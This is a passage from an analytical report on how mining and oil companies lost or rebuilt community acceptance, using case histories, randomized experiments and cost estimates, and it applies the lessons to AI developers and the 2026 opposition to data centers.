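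Most community members didn't know the agency existed, or knew only that someone was watching the mines. The consultants suggested that this could be a kind of endorsement, because people who trust the oversight don't need to follow it. One participant said that "most people would rather go fishing". That is plausible, but low awareness alone doesn't show whether people are content or uninformed. The review also found that the agency did not track what happened to its recommendations, although an earlier review had told it to do so in 2009.

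The arrangement had a flaw that became serious only when the company ran out of money. The Canadian Press' *Receiver appointed to oversee winding down of Ekati diamond mine in N.W.T* (2026) reports that Ekati's owner obtained creditor protection in May 2026 and had a receiver by July. Global News' *Jobs hang in the balance* links the decline of Canada's diamond industry to laboratory-grown stones and American tariffs, and loss of acceptance doesn't seem to have caused the owner's financial trouble.

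The government of the Northwest Territories is now responsible for closing the Ekati diamond mine, which has ten open pits. It pays for the closure and the mine's watchdog from a $326 million security fund that the former operator set aside, according to Niemuth (2026), in *Gov't consultations underway on shutdown of N.W.T.'s Ekati diamond mine watchdog*. The territorial and federal governments wrote to the Indigenous signatories to ask whether to end the agreement and spend the watchdog's share on cleanup, Blake reported in *NWT and Ottawa consider shutting down Ekati watchdog* (2026).

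The agency replied that oversight matters most when the government is under pressure to save money. It cited the agreement, under which it "shall exist until full and final reclamation of the project site" (quoted in Blake, *Ekati watchdog holds annual meeting amid uncertainty*, 2026). The governments had not announced a decision by mid-November. If they close the agency, it will disappear after nearly 30 years, just when the people responsible for the site have the strongest reason to cut corners. An AI watchdog that depended on one developer's revenue would have the same weakness.

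### Citizens' councils after the Exxon Valdez

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Residents had warned of such an accident for years, and many blamed complacency in the industry and the government. They wanted a permanent body of their own to watch the tankers and the oil terminal at Valdez, modeled on a similar arrangement at the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland.

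The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council began work within a year. Towns, Alaska Native organizations, fishing groups and others affected by the spill choose its board, and the oil companies appoint none of the members. A second council watches the oil industry in Cook Inlet, to the west. The federal law that followed the spill provides for both councils.

A 1990 contract commits Alyeska, the consortium that runs the Trans-Alaska pipeline and the terminal, to fund this council for as long as oil flows through the pipeline. The two sides renegotiate the amount periodically. The contract also guarantees the council's independence and gives it access to the terminal, but as at Ekati, the council can only advise.

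The council uses its funding to hire scientists and engineers, so it can answer the industry's studies with its own. In the 1990s it argued that vapor from loading tankers was an important source of benzene, which causes cancer, in Valdez's air. Alyeska disputed this but later installed vapor controls at the terminal. The council also pressed for strong escort tugs and for radar to detect icebergs in the shipping lane. Regulators and the new federal law also helped make shipping safer, so it's hard to say how much the council contributed.

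It has also stayed critical of Alyeska. In 2023, after workers raised concerns, it published an assessment that found serious problems in how the company managed safety at the terminal. A body captured by the company would probably not have published that.

The councils did less to build trust in Exxon itself. The company fought punitive damages until 2008. A jury had awarded $5 billion, an appeals court halved that, and the Supreme Court cut it to about $500 million. Many fishermen were bitter about it. The councils gave residents reason to believe that someone would notice danger, which is closer to confidence in governance than to trust in a company.

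### Redesigning the project

At Quellaveco, a copper deposit in southern Peru, local people won changes to the mine itself. Under an environmental study that Peru approved in 2000, the mine would have used groundwater from the highlands, and farmers in the dry region of Moquegua objected. In 2011 the regional president, Martín Vizcarra, convened talks between the owner, Anglo American, and local authorities and organizations.

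The talks lasted more than a year and ended in 2012 with 26 commitments. Anglo American agreed not to use groundwater and to take water mainly from the Titire, a river of little use to farmers because of its natural contamination. It also agreed to build a dam on another river, which would store water for local users as well as the mine. It promised a development fund of 1 billion soles over the life of the mine and a committee to follow up on the commitments.

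Anglo American approved construction of Quellaveco in 2018 and produced its first copper there in 2022. The outcome was different from Quilish's, though people in both places feared for their water. At Quellaveco, a regional government they had elected led the negotiations, and the company changed its water source before it started to build.

Conflict continued after the agreement. Farmers protested in 2019, saying that construction was contaminating their river, and the company suspended part of the work. This suggests that many people had accepted the mine on conditions and were watching whether the company met them. We can't tell how much of the acceptance came from the new water plan and how much from the development fund.

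Waihi, a town in New Zealand, has an open-pit gold mine, Martha, in its center. The mine closed in 1952, and a new company reopened it as a pit in the late 1980s. In 2001 the ground above old workings collapsed in a residential area. A decade later the American company Newmont, which then owned the mine, applied to dig a new mine, Correnso, beneath people's homes.

Some residents fought the plan because they worried about blasting and the value of their houses. It went ahead under legal conditions that limited vibration from blasting. Newmont offered owners directly above the workings a choice between selling to the company and taking a one-time payment to stay. Households that felt enough vibration received regular payments, with more going to those worse affected, under a formula they could check.

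The Waihi case supports the idea that payment works better when combined with limits on harm. It is less clear that the mine regained trust. Many families and shops depend on the mine, as in the company towns that Glückler and Gutiérrez discuss. Residents who could not accept it were able to sell and leave, which would have reduced opposition even if nobody had changed their mind.

### What the successes have in common

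The table gives a judgment on each case. The judgments about trust are the least certain, because hardly anyone surveyed the same people before and after a concession.

| Case | Was trust rebuilt? | Was opposition quieted? | Did conduct improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency initiative | Slightly, among executives, toward politicians | Unknown | More disclosure, uncertain effect on corruption |
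| Red Dog agreement | Probably among many owners, less in Kivalina | Mostly | Yes, over hunting, less clearly over water |
| Alaska dividend | Not shown for oil companies | Unknown | No evidence of it |
| Panguna payments | No | For some years | Too little |
| Ekati watchdog | Among professionals who dealt with it | Unknown | Yes, in specific instances |
| Exxon Valdez councils | In oversight more than in Exxon | Partly | Yes, along with new laws |
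| Quellaveco dialogue | Partly | Enough to build the mine | Yes, before construction |
| Waihi conditions | Unclear | Mostly | Yes, through limits on blasting |

Conduct improved more often than trust demonstrably did. These features recur where it improved, although no case has them all:

- People could refuse the project, or at least delay it, while they were negotiating. NANA owned the land, and Moquegua's regional government could make a stalled project wait longer. Delay is expensive for a mining company.
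- The company changed something physical, such as its source of water or the timing of its trucks. It did not only pay for the damage.
- A contract, permit or law recorded the promise, so that a new owner or manager could not quietly drop it. Ekati's watchdog survived several changes of ownership this way.
- The people at risk chose at least some of the overseers, who could examine the company's data, hire their own experts and publish what they found.
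- Payments followed a rule that people knew in advance and did not depend on their keeping quiet.
- Funding was meant to last as long as the danger. The Prince William Sound council's contract comes closest. Ekati's agreement promised this too, but with no protected money behind the promise once the company failed.

The listed concessions do not guarantee acceptance. Panguna also had a formal agreement and a published royalty, but landowners had no power to refuse and the damage continued.

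Published cases are also a biased sample. Researchers can identify a lost license more easily than a secure one, as Dumbrell and colleagues say of their own collection, in which 36 of 47 projects were in trouble. Their collection also includes only work in English. The individual histories here are instead biased toward successes, because companies, governments and consultants like to describe them, and a dialogue that produced nothing may go unreported.

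This can make a useless feature look effective. If eight out of ten celebrated mines had held a formal dialogue, that would mean little unless fewer of the failed mines had held one, and nobody has counted the dialogues that failed. Dumbrell and colleagues recommend following projects over time. The best such study would track every project from the day it offers a given concession and record how many are still accepted ten years later.

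## Experiments on disclosure, payment and a say in decisions

People usually learn something from information about an industry's revenues but seldom act on it. Offers of money can make people less willing to accept a project. Consultation has more promising results, though few experiments separate its effects from those of information. Experiments avoid a weakness of case histories, which is that companies choose when to make a concession and to whom.

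### What random assignment adds

A mine that consults its neighbors may also be cleaner or richer than one that doesn't, or in a calmer region, which makes the effect of consultation hard to isolate. In an experiment, researchers decide by lottery which people or villages get disclosure, payment or a say in decisions. The groups then differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a large difference in how they later answer survey questions probably comes from what they were given.

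With two treatments, the basic analysis is:

outcome = α + β₁T₁ + β₂T₂ + error

T₁ is 1 for people who got the first treatment and 0 for everyone else, and T₂ is defined the same way for the second treatment. α is the average acceptance in the untreated control group, and β₁ and β₂ are the amounts by which each treatment changes that average. If 40 percent of the control group accept a mine and 46 percent of the first treatment group do, β₁ is 6 percentage points. The equation resembles those in the mining surveys, but here the treatments were assigned by lottery, so people's acceptance could not have determined which treatment they got.

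Researchers can't easily randomize a national disclosure rule, because everyone can read what a government publishes, which leaves no comparison group. *Transparency and accountability in the extractives sector* (Rathinam, Cardoz and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason why good evidence on transparency is scarce. It synthesizes seven evaluations, six of them randomized, of smaller measures such as village meetings and text messages. 3ie, which funds studies of development programs, paid for all seven and published the synthesis.

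### Publishing information

In 2011, Ghana passed a law requiring the government to publish its oil receipts. The law also created an independent citizens' committee to monitor the money and report to the public.

Five years later, researchers interviewed 3,526 adults in 120 of the country's 216 districts, deliberately including many local leaders. *Does information matter?* (Brunnschweiler, Edjekumhene and Lujala, 2019) reports that people knew little about oil and mining revenues and were very dissatisfied with how the government used them. Yet few had looked for more information or even discussed the subject with friends or family. The same was true of elected local representatives.

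*Transparent for Whom?* (Lujala, Brunnschweiler and Edjekumhene, 2020) attributes the problem to how officials published the information, mainly through websites, newspapers and meetings in regional capitals. Radio, television and local meetings would have reached more people. The paper rules out a lack of felt entitlement as the cause, because over 90 percent of respondents completely agreed that they had a right to benefit from the money.

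Ghanaians who knew more about the revenues also discussed them more often, but this was only a correlation. People who already cared about the subject may have learned more about it.

A randomized trial in the same 120 districts gives better evidence. The citizens' committee held meetings for local officials in some districts, sent phone messages in others, did both in a third group and neither in the rest. The analysis covers 3,516 people. According to 3ie's *Evaluating how Ghana's Petroleum Revenue Management Act has improved transparency and accountability* (2019), the meetings increased knowledge of the revenues among district assembly members but not among ordinary citizens. Phone messages increased knowledge among both officials and citizens.

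Knowledge had little effect on what people did. None of the treatments made local officials more inclined to create transparency. It is unclear whether the treatments made people more willing to demand it. 3ie reports in one place that combining meetings with messages had no effect, and in another that it had some effect on assembly members and citizens. Rathinam and colleagues credit the phone messages with making citizens more willing to demand transparency.

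*You Need to Have this Information!* (2023) reports a later experiment that showed videos to 2,300 Ghanaians. Information about oil revenues increased people's knowledge, their satisfaction with how the government handled the money, and their intention to demand more accountability. But intentions are easier to change than actions. Information can also make people more suspicious. In *Understanding the resource curse* (2021), videos about a gas discovery led Tanzanians to expect more corruption, though the findings do not support the idea that such expectations are self-fulfilling.

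The most detailed trial took place in Cabo Delgado, a poor province in northern Mozambique, after companies found one of the world's largest gas fields nearby. In *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 206 communities into three groups. In 50 communities, only the local leader learned about the gas, the expected revenue and residents' legal rights. In another 101, residents learned this too, through meetings, community theater and pamphlets. The remaining 55 were the control group.

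The researchers surveyed about 2,000 heads of household and also observed behavior. For example, they gave leaders money for food at community meetings and recorded how much the leaders kept. These are the differences from the control group:

| Outcome | Only the leader informed | Whole community informed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who had heard of the gas discovery | No detectable change | +25 points |
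| Residents' score on a knowledge index | No detectable change | +17 points |
| Share of the meeting money that leaders kept | +14 points | No detectable change |
| Chance of a violent event within 5 km | No detectable change | −5 to −9 points, depending on the data |

Leaders who received the information did not pass it on, and they kept 14 percentage points more of the community's money, a large increase over the control group's average of 23 percent. When everyone was informed, residents' participation in community affairs rose by 0.14 standard deviations, and their demand for accountability rose slightly, by 0.06.

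Residents in the informed communities also became more optimistic about what the gas would bring them, which was the trial's closest measure of acceptance of the industry. This result is less reliable than the others because it covers only people who had heard of the discovery, and the campaign changed who had heard of it.

*Information and accountability* (Cohen, Kolstad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people object when someone keeps information from them. In a laboratory experiment in Angola, participants could, at a cost to themselves, punish decision makers who withheld information. They did not hold decision makers accountable for withholding it, so decision makers could gain from secrecy and had less reason to share the money fairly. The researchers suggest that participants gave too little attention to the rules under which decisions were made.

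The Angolan result casts doubt on the assumption that secrecy alone will make a company lose its social license, but a laboratory game can't show how people would treat a real company that hid an accident.

### Offering money

Offering people money to accept an unwanted project can make them less willing to accept it, contrary to what economists would usually expect. For *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site, and 50.8 percent said yes. When offered money, only 24.6 percent did. In a second survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. The size of the offer made no difference, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

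The Swiss study asked the same people both questions, with and without an offer, instead of comparing randomly chosen groups. Some people may therefore have taken the second question as a hint to reconsider.

The usual explanation is crowding out, in which a payment weakens a person's sense of duty. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, set out a version of the Swiss researchers' model. A resident chooses how much to support a project, s, to get the most from:

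p(s) × (b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s)

Here p(s) is the chance that the project goes ahead, b is its benefit to the resident, e is the harm it does, and r is the payment. The moral satisfaction of supporting it is m(s, r), and c(s) is the effort that support takes. A higher payment increases support only if:

pₛ + mₛᵣ > 0

The term pₛ is how much a little more support raises the project's chances of going ahead. It is positive, and it matters because residents are paid only if the project goes ahead. The term mₛᵣ is how much a higher payment changes the satisfaction a resident gets from giving a little more support. If money crowds out duty, mₛᵣ is negative, and when it is larger in magnitude than pₛ, a higher payment reduces support.

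Simora and colleagues then ran a proper randomized test. They asked 6,568 Germans how they would vote in an imaginary referendum on new power lines near their homes, and told everyone that the country's shift to renewable energy required more lines. Without an offer of money, 66.8 percent voted yes. The others received one of these offers:

| Yearly offer per household | Yes votes if the community gets the money | Yes votes if the household gets the money |
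|---|---|---|
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |

Only the household offers of €100 and €250 had a statistically detectable effect. They lowered support by about 5 points, far less than the drop in Switzerland. When the researchers left out city residents, who are unlikely to get a power line next door, no offer had a detectable effect. The safest conclusion is that payments of this size did not raise support.

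Crowding out may not be the main reason. Among people who voted no despite an offer, 37 percent said they took the money as a bad sign, while only 10 percent said it was too little. An offer can make people wonder what the company knows about the danger. German law also requires towns to spend the community payments on conservation, and another use, such as a new school, might have been more popular.

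Other studies also found that payments had mixed effects. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition to a waste site. Jed Cohen and colleagues (2016), cited by Simora and colleagues, found that community payments slightly increased acceptance in most European Union countries but reduced it in Germany. But in a randomized experiment reported in *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2024), financial incentives reduced free riding, meaning wanting the benefits of nuclear power but not the waste.

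Money does not always do lasting damage to people's motives, either. *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (Vorlaufer et al., 2023) studied land users in Uganda who had been paid for conservation under a randomized program. Six years after the payments ended, the researchers offered them a choice of tree seedlings and found no sign that the money had made them care less about the environment. But these people were paid for doing something useful, whereas a waste site's neighbors would be paid for putting up with a risk.

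### Being consulted

To isolate the effect of having a say, researchers need to vary whether people are consulted while keeping the decision the same. Psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley came close in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), in which students worked toward a goal that someone else set. Students who could comment before the goal was set rated the procedure as fairest. Those who could comment only afterward, when it was too late to change the goal, still rated the procedure as fairer than students who could not comment at all.

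This fits the Australian surveys, in which trust rose as people felt more heard, even though they saw no more opportunities to take part in decisions. But the students had little at stake, and they rated the fairness of a procedure rather than their willingness to accept a mine.

Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues studied a more realistic case, the choice of a nuclear waste site in Switzerland. They wrote short scenarios that varied the fairness of the process, the distribution of burdens and whether the outcome was good or bad. In all three studies, people ranked scenarios with a fair process highest and those with a bad outcome lowest, while distribution mattered little. The result was similar in the Australian experiment with an imaginary mine, where information about governance and engagement increased acceptance.

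A trial in Uganda tested the effect of holding meetings about oil, covering more than 3,000 households in just over 100 villages. All the villages got the same written information, but only some sent representatives to a two-day forum with officials and the oil industry, where they also drew up action plans. Rathinam and colleagues report that the forums increased people's trust that decision makers would share information. People also attended more village meetings and sought more information. The forums did not change whom people credited or blamed, including the oil company, and brought no detectable improvement in public services.

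*Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022) compared information with discussion in Tanzania. Of 2,000 people sampled, 300 were assigned to watch a video about the country's gas, and 400 to watch the video and attend a national event with small-group discussions and expert panels. The video alone produced only marginal gains in knowledge, according to Rathinam and colleagues, while the discussions increased knowledge and changed opinions but made people only slightly more likely to demand transparency.

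Rathinam and colleagues conclude that information works better when people can discuss it, but the evidence they cite from Mozambique is weaker than their summary suggests. In half of the communities where everyone received information, small groups also discussed how to spend the gas money. Armand and colleagues found no clear difference between those communities and the other half. The gains in Mozambique seem to have come mostly from informing everyone.

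Requiring companies to consult the public does not necessarily make them behave better. In 2006, India extended its public hearing requirement to mines of 5 to 25 hectares. In a non-randomized study, researchers compared 934 mines of different sizes before and after the change. They found no significant effect on air pollution, water pollution or forest cover, and anecdotal reports suggested that some mines ignored the rule. The hearings did not measurably increase costs or delay approval, though the cost data were imprecise.

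### Letting residents check

Independent oversight is harder to test in a randomized trial than meetings are. In the closest trial, in Ecuador and Peru, 24 teams of local monitors received smartphones, drones and training at randomly staggered times. Rathinam and colleagues report that the teams detected more oil spills and reported more of them to the authorities and the media. This supports the evidence from Ekati and Prince William Sound that outsiders with their own equipment and experts can find problems. The trial did not test whether local people became more accepting of the oil companies, and finding more spills could well have made them less accepting.

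### Where experiments disagree with surveys and histories

The findings differ most on what trust does. In the mining surveys, people who trust an industry more are more accepting of it. In Uganda, trust in decision makers' willingness to share information rose, but interviews and other qualitative evidence suggest that lobbying and protests increased too. People may protest more when they think someone will listen. A company that judged the forums by whether protests fell would have considered them a failure.

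The German experiment's result on payment seems to contradict the Chilean survey, in which people who saw more benefits for communities were more accepting of mining. But the survey can't show that the benefits caused the acceptance. Chileans may also have been thinking of jobs and roads they could see, while Germans were judging a hypothetical payment.

The experiments don't refute the more favorable case histories. At the Red Dog mine, the landowners could refuse the project, and they negotiated their share before work began. None of the payment experiments gave people that bargaining power. They tested an offer made by someone else, which is closer to what a town gets when a developer arrives with a plan and an offer of money.

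The international transparency initiative seems to have raised trust among business executives, but Ghana's experience also gives reason to doubt that it did so among the general public. Ghana has complied since 2010, yet most Ghanaians never received the information.

### Applying this to AI companies

None of these experiments involved an AI company, so they did not test whether people would be more accepting of one if it underwent outside audits, published safety results, paid for training data or shared its profits. They also did not test whether it matters who makes a safety promise.

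Some of these results should apply to AI developers better than others. A developer that publishes a long safety report on its website is likely to have the same problem as in Ghana, because most people will never see the report. Briefing only ministers or county officials, as in the Mozambican villages where only leaders were informed, may leave the public no better informed and give the officials an advantage.

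The Swiss result is a poor guide to how authors would respond to payment. Money can crowd out a sense of duty only where people feel one, and few novelists feel a duty to give their books to an AI company. Many think the company already owes them. The result is more relevant to a town whose residents hear that hosting a data center is good for the country and are then offered cash.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show people the same safety promise and randomly vary whether it came from the developer, an outside auditor or a regulator. Other groups could read that the developer pays authors or shares its profits. The sample would need to be large. A poll of 1,000 people split into five groups of 200 could easily miss an effect as small as the one in Germany, because chance alone can produce differences of nearly 10 points between two groups. Offering participants something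 to do, such as writing to their county board about a data center, would also help, because the Ghanaian trial shows that a gain in knowledge may do little to change behavior.

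## What losing acceptance costs

Conflict with neighbors has cost some mines hundreds of millions of dollars and ended others. In the United States, local opposition now blocks or delays dozens of data centers in a single quarter, and voters sided heavily against data centers in November 2026. It is much less clear that AI developers have lost customers or investment because of distrust, and there is no sign that distrust has stopped them from training a model.

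### The price of a delay

Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, examined 50 prolonged or escalated conflicts over mines. Protesters blockaded the project in 25 of them, and at least one person died in 21. Fifteen ended with the project suspended or abandoned. The researchers chose conflicts that were well documented or that they knew from fieldwork, so an ordinary mine's chance of being stopped is probably much lower than 30%.

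The interviewees named delay as the most frequent cost. Several said that a large mine, costing $3 billion to $5 billion to build, lost about $20 million in net present value for each week of delayed production. Net present value is what future income minus future costs is worth today, with later sums counting for less.

The researchers checked the figure against the public accounts of a Latin American mine. A nine-month delay during construction in 2010 added $750 million to its costs, or about $19 million a week. The two figures agree well, but the check covers only one mine, and added project costs are not quite the same as lost present value.

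Smaller disruptions can also be expensive. At one site, a conflict that shut down a few power lines halted the whole operation, at a cost of $750,000 a day. Managers' time was the cost that companies overlooked most often. One company assumed that a site manager would spend 5 percent of the working week on disputes with outsiders, but in one Asia-Pacific country the actual share was as high as 50 percent.

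The largest losses came from projects that never went ahead. Three years after the Esquel referendum in Argentina, the developers wrote off $379 million in assets and gave up reserves they had valued at $1.33 billion.

### Why projects are easiest to stop early

Most of the mines that companies suspended or abandoned were still being planned or built, though such projects made up a smaller share of all the conflicts. Franks and colleagues explain that a project is smaller and easier to contest in its early stages. Later, changing the design costs more, revenue begins, and both the company and the government have more to defend.

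A company has reason to tolerate a more expensive conflict once it has paid for construction. Suppose a mine costs $4 billion to build and will then earn income worth $5 billion today. Before construction, the company expects to gain $1 billion, so the mine isn't worth building if conflict would cost more than that. After construction, the $4 billion is gone whether or not the mine runs, so the company will keep operating unless conflict costs it more than $5 billion.

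Minas Conga, a gold and copper project in northern Peru, shows that a company can stop even after spending heavily. Newmont and Buenaventura, the owners of Yanacocha, also held most of Conga. Their plan would have destroyed or transformed four mountain lakes, two to supply water for the mine and two to hold its waste. People protested for months because they feared for their water, and in November 2011 the owners suspended construction at the government's request. Newmont reported capital spending of $1.455 billion between 2010 and 2012, and Buenaventura reported $498 million in 2012 alone. But much of the mine was still unbuilt, and the decision to continue depended on how much more the owners would have to spend.

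The timing of conflict also affects how a company responds. According to Franks and colleagues, early conflict is more likely to make the company withdraw or redesign the project, as Anglo American did at Quellaveco. Later conflict more often leads to extra social spending, which compensates people for harm without reducing it.

### A few conflicts cause most of the loss

In August 2026, Tadmor and Henisz, in *The costs of conflict*, put a price on 28 cases in Peru. They used more than 920 public documents to estimate what mining companies had lost since 1996 in conflicts with Indigenous communities. The total was $31.9 billion:

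| Kind of cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Money the companies spent | $1.2 billion |
| Losses in their accounts | $0.16 billion |
| Lost production | $6.3 billion |
| Lost opportunities | $24.2 billion |

Only the top two rows, about 4 percent of the total, are amounts that companies spent or wrote off. The rest are estimates of what the companies would have produced or earned without the conflict.

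One project, Rio Blanco, accounts for two-thirds of the total. In 2007 more than 90 percent of voters in three districts rejected the planned copper mine in local referendums. The national government dismissed the votes but suspended the project in 2009. Tadmor and Henisz estimate that a 14-year delay cost $21.2 billion, based on the mine's planned output and copper prices over that period. Their estimate assumes the mine would otherwise have opened on time in 2011 and run as planned. The copper is still in the ground, so an owner may yet sell it.

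The median conflict cost $37.4 million, while the average was $1.1 billion, or $391 million without Rio Blanco. A company that budgets for a typical conflict would therefore be unprepared for a much more expensive one.

A mine that is already operating can still lose a lot of money if its neighbors control something it needs every day, such as a road. Protests and road blockades have disrupted operations at the Las Bambas copper mine on more than 500 days since 2016, at an estimated cost of $4.5 billion.

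Companies that spent more on consultation and social programs before any conflict tended to have lower conflict costs afterward. The correlation was strong (−0.70, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none), but it doesn't prove that the spending prevented conflict.

Some communities may have been easier to work with, which would explain both the smooth programs and the rare protests. The way spending was classified could also produce part of the correlation. A clinic built before a conflict counts as early engagement, but one built afterward counts as a cost of conflict. If a mine's neighbors objected from the start, the company had little time for any spending that would count as early, and 17 of the 28 mines recorded none.

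The choice of cases is another problem. Tadmor and Henisz started with 69 mines and kept those with enough public evidence of dealings with Indigenous communities. A peaceful mine that spent nothing on engagement would leave few documents and probably be excluded. Most of the remaining peaceful mines would then have spent money on engagement, even if the money had no effect.

Spending on early engagement also failed in some places. Rio Tinto spent $57 million on it at La Granja, but cancelled a demonstration plant, at a loss of $25 million, because communities outside the area it had focused on protested.

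Investors seem to care about a company's relationships with its stakeholders. Franks and colleagues cite a 2013 study of 19 small, publicly traded gold-mining companies by Henisz, Dorobantu and Nartey, who attributed two-thirds of the companies' market value to how they engaged with stakeholders and only one-third to the gold in the ground. This is plausible for a small company with one or two deposits, because gold it can't mine is worth little. Good management may explain part of the effect, since a company that handles its neighbors well may also be better at building mines. An AI developer with many sites and customers around the world depends far less on any one community.

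### How many data centers has opposition stopped?

The widely quoted figure of 75 American projects blocked or delayed in early 2026 comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). An analyst at the company 10a Labs maintains this tracker, according to Fortune (2026). Relae and the market intelligence service Heatmap Pro run trackers that count only cancellations.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced investment |
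|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

The second-quarter figures are from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and Relae's are from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Data Center Watch called the first quarter a structural shift rather than a temporary spike, but its count then fell by 40 percent. The two cancellation trackers point to an increase since last year. Relae counted seven cancellations in the third quarter of 2025 and more than twice as many a year later.

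Heatmap Pro's dollar total for the third quarter of 2026 is twice Relae's, so these sums are very rough. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) says its figures are probably too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. But announced investment can overstate the loss, because a developer may announce more than it would ever have built, or build the same data center somewhere else. Data Center Watch and Heatmap also sell information about political risk, which gives them a reason to show that the risk is large.

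Heatmap compares the $260 billion in projects canceled in the first nine months of 2026 with the more than $800 billion that large technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI this year. Companies would have spent the canceled sums over several years, so the comparison doesn't show that opposition has stopped a third of the spending. Fortune puts blocked projects at 8 to 20 percent of one year's capital spending.

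Opposition is also only one cause of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate that up to half of the projects due worldwide this year could be late, and lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment alongside community resistance. According to Fortune, the credit rating agency Moody's saw chip shortages as a more acute limit. A developer that withdraws may have had several of these problems. The clearest evidence in Relae's count is therefore the 11 projects that local governments stopped, seven by formal denial and four by zoning bans, rather than the five that developers withdrew.

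### What a delayed data center costs

The cost of a delay depends heavily on how much the owner has already spent. The following calculation starts from a building cost of $4 billion, the average for Relae's 16 canceled projects. The other inputs are invented. The data center earns $1 billion a year after running costs for six years, and its owner discounts future earnings at 10 percent a year, which means dividing them by 1.1 for each year of waiting. When the center opens, its future earnings are worth:

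$1 billion × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … + 1/1.1⁶) = $4.355 billion

A delay of one year would then cost:

| Situation | Calculation | Cost of the year | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent yet | ($4.355 billion − $4 billion) × (1 − 1/1.1) | $32 million | $0.6 million |
| Center finished, all earnings arrive a year late | $4.355 billion × (1 − 1/1.1) | $396 million | $7.6 million |
| Center finished, first year's earnings lost for good | $1 billion ÷ 1.1 | $909 million | $17.5 million |

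The last row applies if the chips become outdated at the same rate whether or not anyone uses them. Its figure is close to the $20 million a week for a large mine, partly because of the chosen inputs. If the center earned $2 billion a year, even a delay before any spending would cost about $8 million a week.

In this example, residents can stop a data center most easily when stopping it costs the owner least. The owners of canceled projects may therefore have lost far less than the announced investment. An AI developer that urgently needs computing power could lose more than the owner, because it might have to turn customers away.

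### The 2026 ballot

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) counted 47 measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and also found a single industry win. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the city council's decision to rezone 546 acres for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

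Supporters of restrictions won 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes on data center ballot measures. The places that voted weren't a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already upset. But the opposition extends well beyond them. In an NBC News exit poll cited by Lundry, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community.

The wording made a large difference. Advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers went 81 percent against them, while measures that only set up a procedure, without mentioning data centers, averaged 51 percent. The industry's one win was on a procedural measure in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

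Candidates who campaigned against data centers also won prominent races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers" in the state. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new ones. A Newsweek analysis found that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose than those who opposed them (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). But Republicans were more supportive of data centers and did badly everywhere, so party may explain the pattern. The Republicans' broader losses may also explain the swing reported in Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026), unless those counties swung further than similar ones without projects.

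Exit polls overstate an issue's effect on votes if people give credit to any issue a pollster mentions. A survey experiment by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, described by Lundry, tested this. The firm asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether these positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and would probably welcome a low number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss.

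Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that data centers probably flipped few votes. *How did data center skepticism impact elections in southeastern Wyoming?* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that in August, many candidates with tough positions on data centers lost to more moderate ones in an area where developers are building heavily.

Even if data centers mattered little in the election, the results may still affect their construction, because winners tend to act on their promises. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that three newly elected Democratic governors have said they will re-examine the expansion of data centers. Heatmap cites an estimate that Hinojosa's pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned projects in Texas, depending on how the state carries it out. Many of those projects might never have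 gone ahead anyway.

### Customers, staff and investors

There is little sign that distrust has reduced the industry's total number of customers. Americans' use of chatbots has grown even as trust has fallen, and companies would hardly plan to spend $800 billion in a year if they expected demand to shrink. Growth across the industry could still hide losses at a single company. Someone who boycotts ChatGPT and switches to Claude costs OpenAI money without reducing the use of AI. An effect on hiring would be even harder to see from outside, because companies don't publish how many candidates turn them down or why.

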